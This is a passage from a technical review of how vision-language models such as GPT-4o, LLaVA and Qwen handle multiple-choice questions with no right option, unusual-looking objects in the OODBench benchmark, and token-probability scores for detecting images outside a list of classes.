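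Corrected labels thus account for slightly more than a third of GPT-4o's shortfall against SigLIP 2, but the corrections are themselves uncertain. In a second round, annotators re-examined images whose original label they had removed, and saw the old and new labels alongside anonymous suggestions from GPT-4o and SigLIP 2. They adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own in about half of the disputed cases. GPT-4o's accuracy on all the re-examined images rose from 34% to 55%. The true gap may therefore be even smaller, but the suggestions may have influenced the annotators, and the researchers do not report how the second round changed SigLIP 2's score.

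The relabelled classes also leave out most wild animals, which are hard to identify without expertise. In the one exception, where an expert relabelled 159 pictures of weasels, mink, polecats and ferrets, the gap widened from 3.8 points to 7.5, as GPT-4o rose from 64.2% to 84.3% and SigLIP 2 from 67.9% to 91.8%. The sample is small, and a relabelling of the whole validation set is still in preparation, according to *Aiming for Perfect ImageNet-1K*, the Prague group's project page. So far, the narrower gap has been shown mainly for objects, dog breeds and animals that a non-expert can name.

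## Multiple-choice questions with the right answer removed

GPT-4o almost always picked the right name over three random ones in Kisel and colleagues' test. A short list is harder when the right answer is missing. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with multiple-choice questions about pictures. The first version came out in March 2024, and a later revision added newer models.

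One of their questions shows a spider and a fly and asks how the two are related in nature. The options are predatory, competitive, parasitic and symbiotic. GPT-4o correctly chose "predatory". When the researchers removed that option, GPT-4o still wrote that the relationship was predatory, but described this as a type of competitive relationship and chose "competitive".

### Three ways to make a question unsolvable

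The questions come from MMBench, a benchmark that tests many skills, such as reading text in a picture, comparing shapes and predicting what will happen next. Miyai and colleagues dropped the 13% of questions that a model could answer without the picture, then altered the rest in three ways.

They removed the right option from 820 questions, as in the spider example. In 919, they replaced the options with those from another question, so the spider question might offer "running", "play football" and "play basketball". In 356, they kept the question and options but changed the picture, so a question about how two creatures are related might appear with a picture of a tennis racket.

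The researchers checked the results by hand. They discarded a question about how some people were related, for example, because "colleagues" was still an option after they removed "friends". They also left out questions that could be asked about almost any picture, such as how many dogs it shows, which is why the set with unrelated pictures is the smallest.

Each question came with one of three prompts. The first gave no hint that the question might be unsolvable. The second added a rejection option, such as "None of the above". The third added an instruction to give that answer if all the options were wrong. When the picture was unrelated to the question, the option and the instruction referred to that mismatch instead.

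Without a hint, a reply to a question with its right option removed counts as correct if the model declines to answer, says that no option fits, or gives the removed answer. An answer outside the list can therefore count as correct, unlike in the 200-class test. The researchers repeat each question with the options in rotated positions, and the model has to succeed every time. A model that declined 80% of the time, independently in each of three rotations, would pass only 51% of the questions. Real answers to the same question are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but the scores still understate how often a model declines on a single attempt.

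### Dual accuracy

A model that refused every question would get all the unsolvable ones right. To prevent this, Miyai and colleagues pair each unsolvable question with its solvable original and give credit only if the model gets both right. For $N$ pairs,

$$\text{dual accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i\,v_i,$$

where $u_i$ is 1 if the model answers the solvable version correctly and 0 otherwise, and $v_i$ is the same for the unsolvable version. A model that always refuses scores zero, and so does one that always picks an option.

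With no hint, GPT-4o answered 80.2% of the solvable versions correctly and 52.3% of the unsolvable ones, which had the right option removed. It got both versions right for 45.6% of the questions (its dual accuracy). These figures imply that it passed the unsolvable version of 57% of the questions it could answer but only 34% of those it couldn't, so knowing the answer makes it easier to notice that it is missing.

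The researchers compare dual accuracy with a ceiling, the model's accuracy on solvable questions when the prompt tells it to reply with only the letter of an option. This ceiling, which they call an upper bound, is approximate because the two measurements use different prompts. On a set of university-level questions, GPT-4o scored 42.9% when it was free to reason and 27.5% when it had to give just a letter. Strictly, dual accuracy cannot exceed the lower of the two accuracies that make up the pair.

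### The same hint helped one model and hurt another

In the first version of the study, LLaVA-1.5 had a dual accuracy of 0.6% with the right option removed and no hint, against a ceiling of 74.4%. GPT-4V scored 49.0% against a ceiling of 80.0%. Adding a "None of the above" option raised LLaVA-1.5's score to 38.8% but lowered LLaVA-NeXT-34B's from 53.2% to 29.9%. With the instruction instead of that option, LLaVA-1.5 scored 37.1% and LLaVA-NeXT-34B scored 55.2%.

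The revised version uses GPT-4o-mini to interpret replies that simple rules cannot match to an option, and the older models' scores differ slightly from those in the earlier version. The table shows the revised version's scores, in percent, for questions with the right option removed.

| Model | Ceiling | No hint | Rejection option | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.4 | 0.7 | 38.8 | 37.1 |
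| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3 | 50.5 | 29.9 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 86.0 | 4.5 | 29.4 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.7 | 32.2 | 49.0 | 58.5 |
| InternVL2-40B | 91.1 | 43.5 | 55.9 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4V | 80.0 | 52.4 | 50.5 | 56.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 47.8 | 49.0 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 83.2 | 45.6 | 57.8 | 59.3 |

Miyai and colleagues stress the gap between open and commercial models, which is large without a hint, with many open models scoring close to zero. But with the instruction, InternVL2-40B did better than any commercial model. The instruction hurt the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model (0.5 billion parameters), whose score fell from 22.2% to 0.1%.

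LLaVA-NeXT-34B's score fell when the prompt included a rejection option, but that prompt also included an instruction to answer directly with a letter, which the prompt without a hint did not. The instruction may have led the model to pick a letter when it would otherwise have written "none of these is right". Because both things changed at once, the experiment cannot show which of them lowered the score.

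Most models did better when the options were unrelated than when the right answer was missing. Without a hint, GPT-4o's dual accuracy was 56.1% with unrelated options and 65.2% with an unrelated picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 46.1% and 71.1%. LLaVA-OneVision-7B did badly on all three kinds of question, which suggests that it hardly ever declined to answer, even when the options were absurd.

As in the 200-class test, ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy on unsolvable questions. The correlation across models was about 0.4 at most and sometimes below 0.1.

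### Newer models and questions about video

The problem persisted in 2026, at least for small open models and one commercial model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, removed the right option from multiple-choice questions about videos. The table shows how often, in percent, some of the models they tested detected that the right option was missing on the VideoMME benchmark. "Ordinary accuracy" is accuracy on the original questions.

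| Model | Ordinary accuracy | No hint | Rejection option | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.9 | 2.4 | 33.9 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.0 | 0.7 | 17.4 | 16.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 65.3 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 6.5 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 64.3 | 0.0 | 40.9 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 63.7 | 0.0 | 19.9 | 61.7 |

These rates are not dual accuracies, so a model that answered "none" to everything would score 100%. A high rate, such as Qwen2.5-Omni's 61.7%, is therefore not by itself a sign of good judgment. The low rates are easier to interpret. Without a hint, almost no model questioned the options, and even with a hint, most models chose a wrong answer most of the time.

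Like GPT-4o on still pictures, the models were more likely to choose "None of the above" for questions they had originally answered correctly, but the difference was small in practice. They were also nearly as confident in a wrong option as they had been in the right one.

When Wang and colleagues sampled more frames from each video, ordinary accuracy rose but the models detected missing answers less often. The researchers suggest that extra frames make it easier to match an option to something in the video. Questions about the order and causes of events were especially hard. When given a rejection option, Qwen3-VL-8B detected only 2.3% of missing answers on temporal reasoning questions, perhaps because the wrong options often describe things that happened just before or after.

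Asking the models to check each option against the video before answering improved their results. When a rejection option was offered, Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate rose from 17.4% to 48.2%, and InternVL3.5-8B's from 13.6% to 25.7%. Some of the gain could come from the models rejecting all the options more often, even when one is correct. Testing them on questions that kept the right answer as well would have revealed this.

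### Training a model to withhold answers

Miyai and colleagues also tried training on questions from another benchmark, A-OKVQA, after making some of them unsolvable. The best mixture had 60% solvable questions, 20% with the right option removed and 20% with an unrelated picture. About 10,000 examples were enough. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

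When the right option was removed, training raised LLaVA-NeXT-34B's dual accuracy from 53.2% to 63.8%, while the instruction alone raised it to 55.2%. Training raised the 13-billion-parameter version's dual accuracy from 18.3% to 47.6%, compared with 38.8% from the instruction alone. With unrelated pictures, however, the larger model did slightly better with the instruction (72.5%) than after training (70.2%).

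The training also lowered accuracy on solvable questions with the letter-only prompt, from 84.3% to 78.6% for the larger model and from 76.7% to 68.9% for the smaller one. The researchers advise against this training for a model that has to do many other tasks, since it may get worse at those as well.

The models also did not learn to recognize unsolvable questions in general. When the only unsolvable examples in training had unrelated options, LLaVA-NeXT-34B's dual accuracy on unrelated pictures was 26.7%, half its accuracy before this training. Training on missing answers carried over well to unrelated options, which makes sense because those questions also lack a right answer and are easier. It did not help with unrelated pictures.

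He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, ran into the same limit with a different method. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to begin each reply with a decision to answer or abstain. On new questions from their own dataset, the share of correct decisions rose from 56.7% to 86.3%. On two other datasets, it rose only from 53.3% to 56.8% (TUBench) and from 50.6% to 55.4% (UNK-VQA). They describe this as effective generalization, but most of the gain disappeared on questions unlike those used in training.

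Models trained on this kind of data may also learn shortcuts. He and Chen found that a classifier given only the text of Miyai and colleagues' questions could tell solvable from unsolvable ones with about 90% accuracy. Some of this is built into the task, because options about football clearly do not suit a question about spiders. The number of options may also reveal that one is missing, although Miyai and colleagues varied this number in their training set, which should have weakened the clue. A model that has never trained on these questions is less likely to use such clues, so zero-shot results are more reliable than those of a model tuned on similar data.

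Two other methods leave the original model's weights unchanged. One, *CLIP-UP* (Vardi, Nir and Shamir, 2025), uses small trained components to give the generative model a signal from CLIP about how well the picture and text match. In He and Chen's comparison, this improved decisions on TUBench and UNK-VQA by only 2.1 and 0.5 points. The signal seems best suited to unrelated pictures, since a plausible wrong option may also match the picture well.

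Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, change the model's internal activity directly. They use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into many separate features, to find features that are more active when LLaVA-1.6 correctly identifies a question as unanswerable, and others that are more active when it answers correctly. While the model processes the prompt, they strengthen a few of the first group and weaken a few of the second. This worked best for unrelated pictures and unrelated options. It helped less when the right answer was missing, where rejecting the model's least certain answers was competitive. Together with the training results, these findings make it doubtful that one internal signal covers all three kinds of unsolvable question.

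### Why models pick a wrong option

A model might fail because it misreads the picture or because it cannot reject all the options it is given. To separate these causes, Miyai and colleagues put the answer in the prompt, so the question could be answered without the picture. For example, the prompt might say that the answer is three, then ask for the best match from "two", "four", "eight" and "None of the above". LLaVA-NeXT-13B, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL still did very badly, while GPT-4o succeeded on most skills and InternVL2 did fairly well. Misreading the picture therefore cannot be the main reason the first three models fail.

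The researchers conclude that GPT-4o's remaining difficulty is with understanding images. The spider example does not fit this conclusion, because GPT-4o had read the picture correctly. In another example, it reasoned that the magnetic force was greater in the second of two pairs of magnets, then chose the option that the force was smaller there, even though "None of the above" was available. Miyai and colleagues observe that GPT-4o tends to choose the option closest to the missing answer, but here it chose the opposite of that answer.

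They also expected that prompts to reason would mainly help the models that were weak in language. Asking LLaVA-OneVision-7B to think step by step raised its dual accuracy on missing answers from 4.5% to 37.9%, while GPT-4o gained only two points. A second method, which asks the model whether its own answer is true and withdraws it if the model answers no, helped more widely. It raised GPT-4o from 45.6% to 55.2% and InternVL2-8B from 28.5% to 38.7%, so even the models with good language scores had some unused ability to reject a wrong option. But the method also withdrew correct answers from GPT-4o, lowering its accuracy on solvable questions from 80.2% to 69.8%.

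The form of the question may be part of the problem, since asking which option is right implies that one of them is. He and Chen came closest to testing this, though their questions about photographs offered no options. Eight open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable questions when they simply had to answer, but identified 78.0% of them when the prompt asked whether the question was answerable. For three commercial models, the figures were 16.3% and 94.9%.

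Part of this difference reflects a general shift towards labelling questions unanswerable. When asked for a judgment, the open models also labelled 23% of the answerable questions unanswerable, and the commercial models 32%. Overall accuracy still rose by more than 20 points in both groups, so the models had information that they did not use when answering directly. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap between what models can reason out and how they respond to flawed requests, and finds that simple changes to the prompt recovered much of the lost performance. Neither result shows that models fail on multiple-choice questions because the wording presupposes a right answer. Testing this would require changing only whether the wording implies that one of the options is right.

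*Wait, that's not an option* (Góral et al., 2024) tested the effect of format instructions more directly, though only on text models. When given questions with no valid option, the models rejected the options much more often if the prompt no longer required them to choose one. This supports the suspicion that LLaVA-NeXT-34B did worse because the prompt demanded a letter. It may also help explain why the video models almost never objected without a hint, since their prompt told them to select from the options and Miyai and colleagues' basic prompt did not.

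The remaining explanation is that most questions in training have a right answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that long practice on multiple-choice tasks biases models towards choosing an option, and He and Chen suggest that training rewards models for producing answers. Models improve when they train on unsolvable questions, which is consistent with both hypotheses but does not confirm them, because this training could help even if the original cause were something else.

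The underlying language model may also matter. LLaVA-NeXT's dual accuracy on missing answers without a hint rose from 17.8% with 13 billion parameters to 50.5% with 34 billion, although according to Miyai and colleagues both versions were trained on the same visual questions. InternVL2's accuracy rose from 6.8% to 28.5% and then 43.5% across three sizes. A shortage of unsolvable visual questions cannot account for these differences. Testing the training explanation properly would require training otherwise identical models from the start, with and without such questions.

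### From three options to 200 names

Removing the right option from a question is like removing "caracal" from a list of animals. In both cases, a remaining option may be close, and the model has to decide that it is not close enough. Questions with unrelated options are more like far outliers. With no hint, GPT-4o passed 70.0% of the questions with unrelated options but only 52.3% of those with the right answer removed. Similarly, it was much better at rejecting far outliers than near ones.

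Its 52.3% is still not an estimate of how often it would reject an unfamiliar image. The 200-class prompt always included a rejection option, and the model had to give only one acceptable answer rather than succeed in every rotation. With three options, a model can also check each in turn, as Qwen3-VL did with some success on videos. Checking 200 names this way would take a very long reply, and a longer list is more likely to include a wrong name that seems to fit.

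The multiple-choice questions also test much more than naming objects. GPT-4o was weak at locating objects, comparing their attributes and reasoning about their physical properties, skills it doesn't need to tell a caracal from a leopard. Miyai and colleagues left out university-level questions for a related reason. They argue that if a model couldn't have answered the original question, choosing a wrong option shows a lack of knowledge, not necessarily an inability to refuse. The 200-class test uses a different approach, with a prompt that tells the model to choose the rejection option when it is unsure.

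Dual accuracy also records only whether the model passed, so it provides no graded score from which to calculate an AUROC. This would lose little information for models such as InternVL2-76B, whose written scores were nearly all or nothing.

This pairing would be useful in the 200-class test, where in-list images and outliers come from different collections and a model might separate them partly by style or difficulty. Showing each in-list image twice, once with its name on the list and once without, would remove those cues. Repeating Miller and colleagues' missing-name test with a generative model and a rejection option would give a dual accuracy for image classification, as long as the image did not also show another class on the list.

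## Listed objects that look atypical: OODBench

The tests so far mainly catch models that accept images they should reject. Models can also make the opposite error, as GPT-4o did when it rejected a photograph of a centipede, a listed class. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *OODBench* to test for this error, where a model denies that an object is present because it looks unusual or sits at the edge of the scene. Their example is a self-driving car, which must notice every pedestrian, vehicle and traffic sign.

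### Unfamiliar examples of common things

Lin and colleagues do not test models on categories missing from their training data, because outsiders can rarely check what a web-trained model's data contains. Collecting very rare categories would not solve this problem, and the test would then cover things that systems seldom encounter.

They assume instead that the models have seen most common categories, and look for unfamiliar examples of those. In statistical terms this is a covariate shift. The images $x$ come from a different distribution, while the relation between an image and its label $y$ stays the same:

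$$P_{\text{train}}(x)\neq P_{\text{test}}(x),\qquad P_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)=P_{\text{test}}(y\mid x).$$

Damaging the images would not be enough to make them unfamiliar. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web datasets already contain blur and compression artefacts, so most of the distortions in ImageNet-C, an older robustness test, are no longer unfamiliar.

Lin and colleagues count two kinds of object as unfamiliar. One is an object unrelated in meaning to the picture's main subject, such as a book in a living room. The other is an unusual form of a familiar object, such as a skateboard made of cake. They argue that models learn mostly from captions, which describe the main subject in its typical form.

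To check this, OODBench applied its selection method to the training images of COCO, a large set of everyday photographs that many open models learn from, and then searched the text paired with each picture in the models' training data for any mention of the selected object. For 49 of 50 models, the share of objects mentioned was below 5%, even at the upper end of the margin of error. This is good evidence that captions leave out such objects, but weaker evidence that the objects are unfamiliar, because a model's training text may omit the book in one photograph and still mention background books in thousands of others. The 50 models are also closely related (seven are different sizes of InternVL2.5).

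### Choosing the pairs

The images in OODBench come from COCO, LVIS (which has finer categories), and two sets of street scenes, nuScenes and Cityscapes. All four have labels for the objects in each picture. Lin and colleagues used CLIP and BLIP-2, which can both score how well an image matches a text, to find labelled objects that such models miss.

For each picture, both models score every category name, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This causes trouble when a picture shows several labelled objects, because they compete with one another. Suppose a picture shows a person and a book but no laptop, and the scores are 7 for "person", 3 for "book" and 1 for "laptop". The book gets a probability of only 1.8%. Lin and colleagues therefore remove the other labelled objects before calculating each probability. If $z_i$ is the score of the object in question and $Y$ the set of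 labelled objects, its probability is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_i}+\sum_{j\notin Y}e^{z_j}}.$$

The book is now compared only with the laptop and gets a probability of 88%. A model misses an object if this probability is below 5% and an absent category scores higher.

The hard set contains objects that both models miss, and the simple set contains objects that only one misses. The researchers then inspected a sample by hand. After they capped the larger groups, about 18,000 hard and 22,000 simple questions remained. These cover about 20,000 objects, because each object has one question asking whether it is in the image and another asking whether it is absent. For comparison, the researchers drew an ordinary set from image-category pairs that neither model had missed.

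### What the models missed

Lin and colleagues tested ten generative models from 2024 and early 2025. Precision is the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of questions whose right answer is "yes" that it answers correctly. Every simple or hard object is present, so "yes" is right only for the plain question, and recall is the share of objects that a model acknowledges when asked directly. A wrong "yes" can come only from the negated question, so low precision on these sets does not mean that a model invents objects.

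The table shows six of the models, with all figures in percent. The summary table in *OODBench* swaps precision and recall for Qwen2.5-VL, so the figures here follow the benchmark's more detailed tables.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, simple | Accuracy, hard | Precision, ordinary | Precision, hard | Recall, ordinary | Recall, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 | 89.0 | 63.5 | 95.7 | 71.0 |
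| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 | 89.5 | 62.9 | 93.1 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 | 91.2 | 65.1 | 94.7 | 70.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 | 90.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 | 92.1 | 80.2 | 88.3 | 49.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 | 85.2 | 73.4 | 84.3 | 41.5 |

GPT-4o reported 4% of the ordinary objects and 29% of the hard ones as absent. LLaVA-NeXT-8B reported more than half of the hard ones as absent. Qwen2.5-VL did better on the hard set than on the simple one, although Lin and colleagues say that accuracy falls from ordinary to simple to hard for every model.

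Accuracy doesn't show how often the models answered "no". A model that always answers "no" gets every plain question wrong and every negated question right, for an accuracy of 50%. Qwen2.5-VL has the highest hard accuracy in the table because it answered 88% of the negated questions correctly, although it acknowledged only half of the objects.

The same tendency affects the researchers' conclusion that larger models are not consistently better. On three of the four hard image sets, Qwen2-VL was more accurate with 2 billion parameters than with 7 billion. But the larger version had higher recall on all four (68.8% against 63.1% on COCO, for example), so it was better for finding objects.

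Another problem with the negated questions is that a program scored the replies by looking for "yes" or "no". When asked whether a picture did *not* contain a book, GPT-4o replied, "No, the image does not contain a book." The program would count this reply as correct because it contains "no", even though the picture does contain a book. Recall on the plain question is therefore more reliable.

Lin and colleagues also asked the models to count objects and compare the counts. GPT-4o counted correctly only 48% of the time on ordinary images and 36% on hard ones, which show unfamiliar objects.

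### Step-by-step reasoning

OODBench also tested prompts that asked the models to break the information down step by step. It reports gains of about 10 points on hard items for Gemini and the two InternVL models, little change for some others, and losses for the rest. The results look different when the two questions are scored separately. The share of negated questions answered correctly can be calculated from the published figures as twice the accuracy minus the recall. The table shows the results for hard items, in percent.

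| Model | Plain question, direct | Plain question, step by step | Negated question, direct | Negated question, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 65.9 | 65.1 | 61.2 | 81.8 |
| InternVL2-8B | 51.9 | 48.3 | 66.3 | 90.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 57.1 | 57.4 | 59.9 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o | 71.0 | 66.5 | 59.3 | 60.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 41.5 | 48.0 | 85.0 | 80.8 |

Nearly all of the improvement for Gemini and the InternVL models came from the negated question. Reasoning may have helped them with the double negative or only changed how they worded their replies, but they did not find more objects. Recall on hard items fell for eight of the ten models and rose clearly only for LLaVA-NeXT.

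With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary items dropped from 92% to 78%. Again, nearly all of the loss came from the negated question, and the scoring may have caused part of it. When asked whether a street scene did not contain a person, GPT-4o answered that yes, the image contained people. This description was correct, but the scoring program would mark the "yes" as wrong.

### Selecting for failure

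The hard set cannot fairly measure CLIP's performance, because it consists of objects that CLIP missed. If a generative model scores higher on it, that shows only that some of the model's mistakes differ from CLIP's. To compare the two families, researchers would need to choose the objects without using either kind of model, for example by having people pick out unusual ones.

Lin and colleagues also tried GroupViT and LiT as selectors in place of CLIP and BLIP-2, which changed the accuracy of four generative models on COCO by about two points at most. But GroupViT and LiT also match images with texts, so this test does not remove the bias against that family. The results changed much more when the researchers used YOLOv8, a conventional object detector, to collect objects that were difficult for it. Only 206 of the 5,079 hard COCO objects were also in this collection. GPT-4o scored higher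 than Qwen2.5-VL on the YOLOv8 objects (82.5% against 64.3%) but lower on the *OODBench* ones (70.5% against 78.3%).

Lin and colleagues read this contrast as evidence that their objects are out-of-distribution and not just difficult. They note that accuracy fell by similar amounts across models on their own set, but by very different amounts on the detector's set. This shows that the two sets are difficult in different ways, but not that unfamiliarity is the cause. Small or partly hidden objects could also cause many models to fail at once.

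Selecting for failure also concentrates labelling errors. Suppose 1% of labels are wrong, and the selectors miss 90% of the wrongly labelled objects but only 10% of the others. Wrong labels would then make up

$$\frac{0.01\times0.9}{0.01\times0.9+0.99\times0.1}=8.3\%$$

of the selected objects, more than eight times their original share. Checking a sample by hand would leave many of them in place.

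The hard items from LVIS look suspicious for this reason. All ten models scored below 50% on them, from 34.6% for InternVL2-8B to 49.1% for Qwen2-VL-7B, so random answers would have done better. Gemini scored 35.2% on these items and 86.8% on the hard items from Cityscapes. When ten models tend to say an object is absent and two others have already missed it, the object may be nearly invisible or not there at all. The models could also be missing the same visible objects, and only a full check of the images would settle which explanation is right.

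### A high score with no ability to reject

The benchmark tests whether a model recognizes an object, and gives it no way to flag the picture as unusual. "Yes" is the right answer for the cake skateboard whether or not the model has noticed the cake. The label is also debatable, since the object could reasonably be called a cake and not a skateboard.

Suppose two models can answer "skateboard" or "leopard" or reject the image, and both are given the cake skateboard and a caracal. By the benchmark's labels, the skateboard is an in-list image and the caracal is an outlier. The first model accepts anything that loosely resembles a listed class, so it answers "skateboard" and "leopard". The second accepts only typical examples, so it rejects both images. Each model gets one image right, but *OODBench* would mark only the first model correct, and an outlier test would mark only the second correct.

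A model that always asserts that the object is present would score 100% in accuracy, precision and recall on the simple and hard sets without looking at the images. Given a list of 200 names and no threshold to adjust, the same model would accept every outlier. Asking each question both ways protects against a bias towards "yes" or "no", but not against a bias towards asserting presence. The ordinary set probably also asks only about objects that are present, since GPT-4o's recall on ordinary Cityscapes items was 98.1%, almost the same as its 98.4% in a separate test that asked only about labelled objects.

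Including absent objects would expose such a model. *ORIC* (2025) does this with objects that do not suit their surroundings, testing whether models miss those that are present or report those that are absent. In one of its examples, GPT-5 correctly identifies a computer mouse in an office but misses a train in the same picture. A model newer than any of the ten can therefore still overlook an object in an unlikely place, though one example cannot show how often this happens.

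## Reading token probabilities instead of the written answer

The tests so far used the models' written answers. A label or a "yes" gives no score to threshold, and many models write confidence figures that are nearly all 0 or 100. Token probabilities change gradually, so they might separate two images that get the same written answer.

At each step, these probabilities come from raw scores called logits, one for every token in the model's vocabulary (32,000 for LLaVA-1.5), which go through a softmax. If $\ell_u$ is the logit of token $u$, given the image $x$, the prompt $q$ and the tokens $y_{<k}$ already written, then

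$$P(u\mid x,q,y_{<k})=\frac{e^{\ell_u}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}.$$

The model writes one of these tokens, often simply the most probable, and repeats the process with the longer text.

### Three scores

A user can ask whether the image shows any of the listed classes and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Different spellings are usually different tokens, so *SAGE* (2026), which uses this score to match pictures to meanings of a word, adds them up:

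$$S_{\text{yes}}(x)=\frac{m_{\text{yes}}}{m_{\text{yes}}+m_{\text{no}}},\qquad m_{\text{yes}}=\sum_{u\in\{\text{YES},\,\text{Yes},\,\text{yes}\}}e^{\ell_u},$$

with $m_{\text{no}}$ defined in the same way. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026) uses a similar score for LLaVA as the counterpart to cosine similarity in CLIP and SigLIP, since both give one number for an image and a text.

Another score is the likelihood of each class name. If the $i$-th name consists of the tokens $t_{i,1},\dots,t_{i,m_i}$, its length-normalised likelihood is

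$$L_i(x)=\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{k=1}^{m_i}\log P(t_{i,k}\mid x,q,t_{i,<k}),$$

and the largest $L_i$ can serve as the membership score. Without the division by $m_i$, this is the log of the probability that the model would write exactly those tokens. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, used that version to match captions to images.

The third score is the probability of the rejection option. Suppose each option has a one-token label, such as a letter, and $z_0$ is the logit for the rejection option and $z_1,\dots,z_K$ are the logits for the listed classes. Then

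$$R(x)=\frac{e^{z_0}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}e^{z_j}},$$

and the membership score is $1-R(x)$. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, apply the same softmax to the options of ordinary multiple-choice questions.

A hypothetical example shows what the rejection probability could add. A model has to choose between three kinds of cat and "none of these", first for a photograph of a leopard and then for one of a caracal.

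| Image | | A: leopard | B: lion | C: cheetah | D: none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | logit | 8.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| | probability | 96.9% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Caracal | logit | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| | probability | 51.5% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 34.5% |

If the model always writes the most probable token, it answers "A" both times and falsely accepts the caracal. But the membership scores are 99.3% for the leopard and 65.5% for the caracal, so a threshold of 90% accepts only the leopard.

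Reading token probabilities would be most useful for models that rarely choose the rejection option. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) replaced the right answer in questions about bird species with "None of the above". When the options did not contain class names, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "None of the above" only 3.2% of the time. The probability of that option may still have been higher on these questions than on ones with a right answer, but the written answers cannot show this.

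Rescaling the probabilities of the listed class names can hide an outlier if there is no rejection option. Suppose the listed names together have a probability of 90% for one image and 5% for another, because the model would have called the animal in the second image a caracal, which is not on the list. A softmax over the listed names alone makes both totals 100% and removes the difference. The probabilities should therefore not be rescaled when the aim is to detect outliers.

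### Name length and common wordings

Suppose a model gives "tiger", a single token, a probability of 0.2. It gives "snow" 0.1 and then "leopard" 0.9, so "snow leopard" has a total probability of 0.09 and ranks below "tiger". Length normalisation reverses the ranking, because the geometric mean of 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.3. Total probability puts long names at a disadvantage, but normalisation can favour them because their later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones.

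Zhang and colleagues tried both versions, which they called "probabilistic inference", in their study of why generative models classify images badly. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on ImageNet and on Stanford Cars, an image dataset covering 196 car models. In the first row, the generative models wrote an answer without seeing a list.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, ImageNet | LLaVA-1.5-7B, cars | BLIP2-2.7B, ImageNet | BLIP2-2.7B, cars |
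|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | 22.8 | 0.0 | 25.3 | 0.0 |
| Likelihood, tokens summed | 34.8 | 26.7 | 21.0 | 48.8 |
| Likelihood, tokens averaged | 35.3 | 18.2 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| Averaged, with image-free correction | 47.6 | 48.8 | 38.7 | 69.2 |

BLIP2 never wrote a car's full name correctly, but choosing the name with the highest summed likelihood gave the right one out of 196 almost half the time. Averaging the likelihoods instead of summing them reduced this to 1.2%. Car names may be especially prone to the problem of predictable later tokens because they are long and formulaic.

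The correction in the last row compares each name's likelihood with its likelihood when the model gets no image. It helped in every case, which suggests that much of the error came from the names themselves. Both models still scored below CLIP ViT-L/14, which reached 77.5% on the cars.

Lin and colleagues explain why such a correction works. A caption's likelihood depends partly on how common the wording is, whatever the picture shows. In one of their examples, a model slightly prefers "people are cooking in a kitchen" to the correct "people are posing in a kitchen". Their corrected score is

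$$\log P(t\mid x)-\alpha\log P(t),$$

where $P(t)$ is the text's likelihood without a meaningful image and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. They estimate $P(t)$ by showing the model images of random noise, so no training is needed. The full correction tends to overrate rare texts. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison token by token, to find which words in an answer depend on the picture.

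The corrected score can be interpreted as how much the image raises the likelihood of a name, which makes it attractive for outlier detection. A photo of a caracal might raise the likelihood of "leopard" a little and "harmonica" not at all, while a photo of a leopard should raise "leopard" a lot. However, Lin and colleagues tested the score only on choosing between captions, where one option is always right.

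The yes/no score can be biased too. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Penalization of Language Priors* (2024) argues that a model asked whether the fox in a meaningless image is brown should give "yes" and "no" equal probability. If it gives "yes" 80%, the method divides the probabilities for real images by those for the meaningless one, so an 80% "yes" for a real image becomes 50%. This correction makes sense for the fox question but less sense for a membership question, because a blank image shows none of the listed classes and the right answer is "no".

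### Computing cost and access

Class-name likelihood must be calculated separately for every name. Zhang and colleagues say this is 1,000 times slower on ImageNet than having the model write an answer, so they used only 1,000 test images from each dataset. Lin and colleagues note that a model can process all the tokens of a known text in parallel. This speeds up each calculation, but every name still needs its own.

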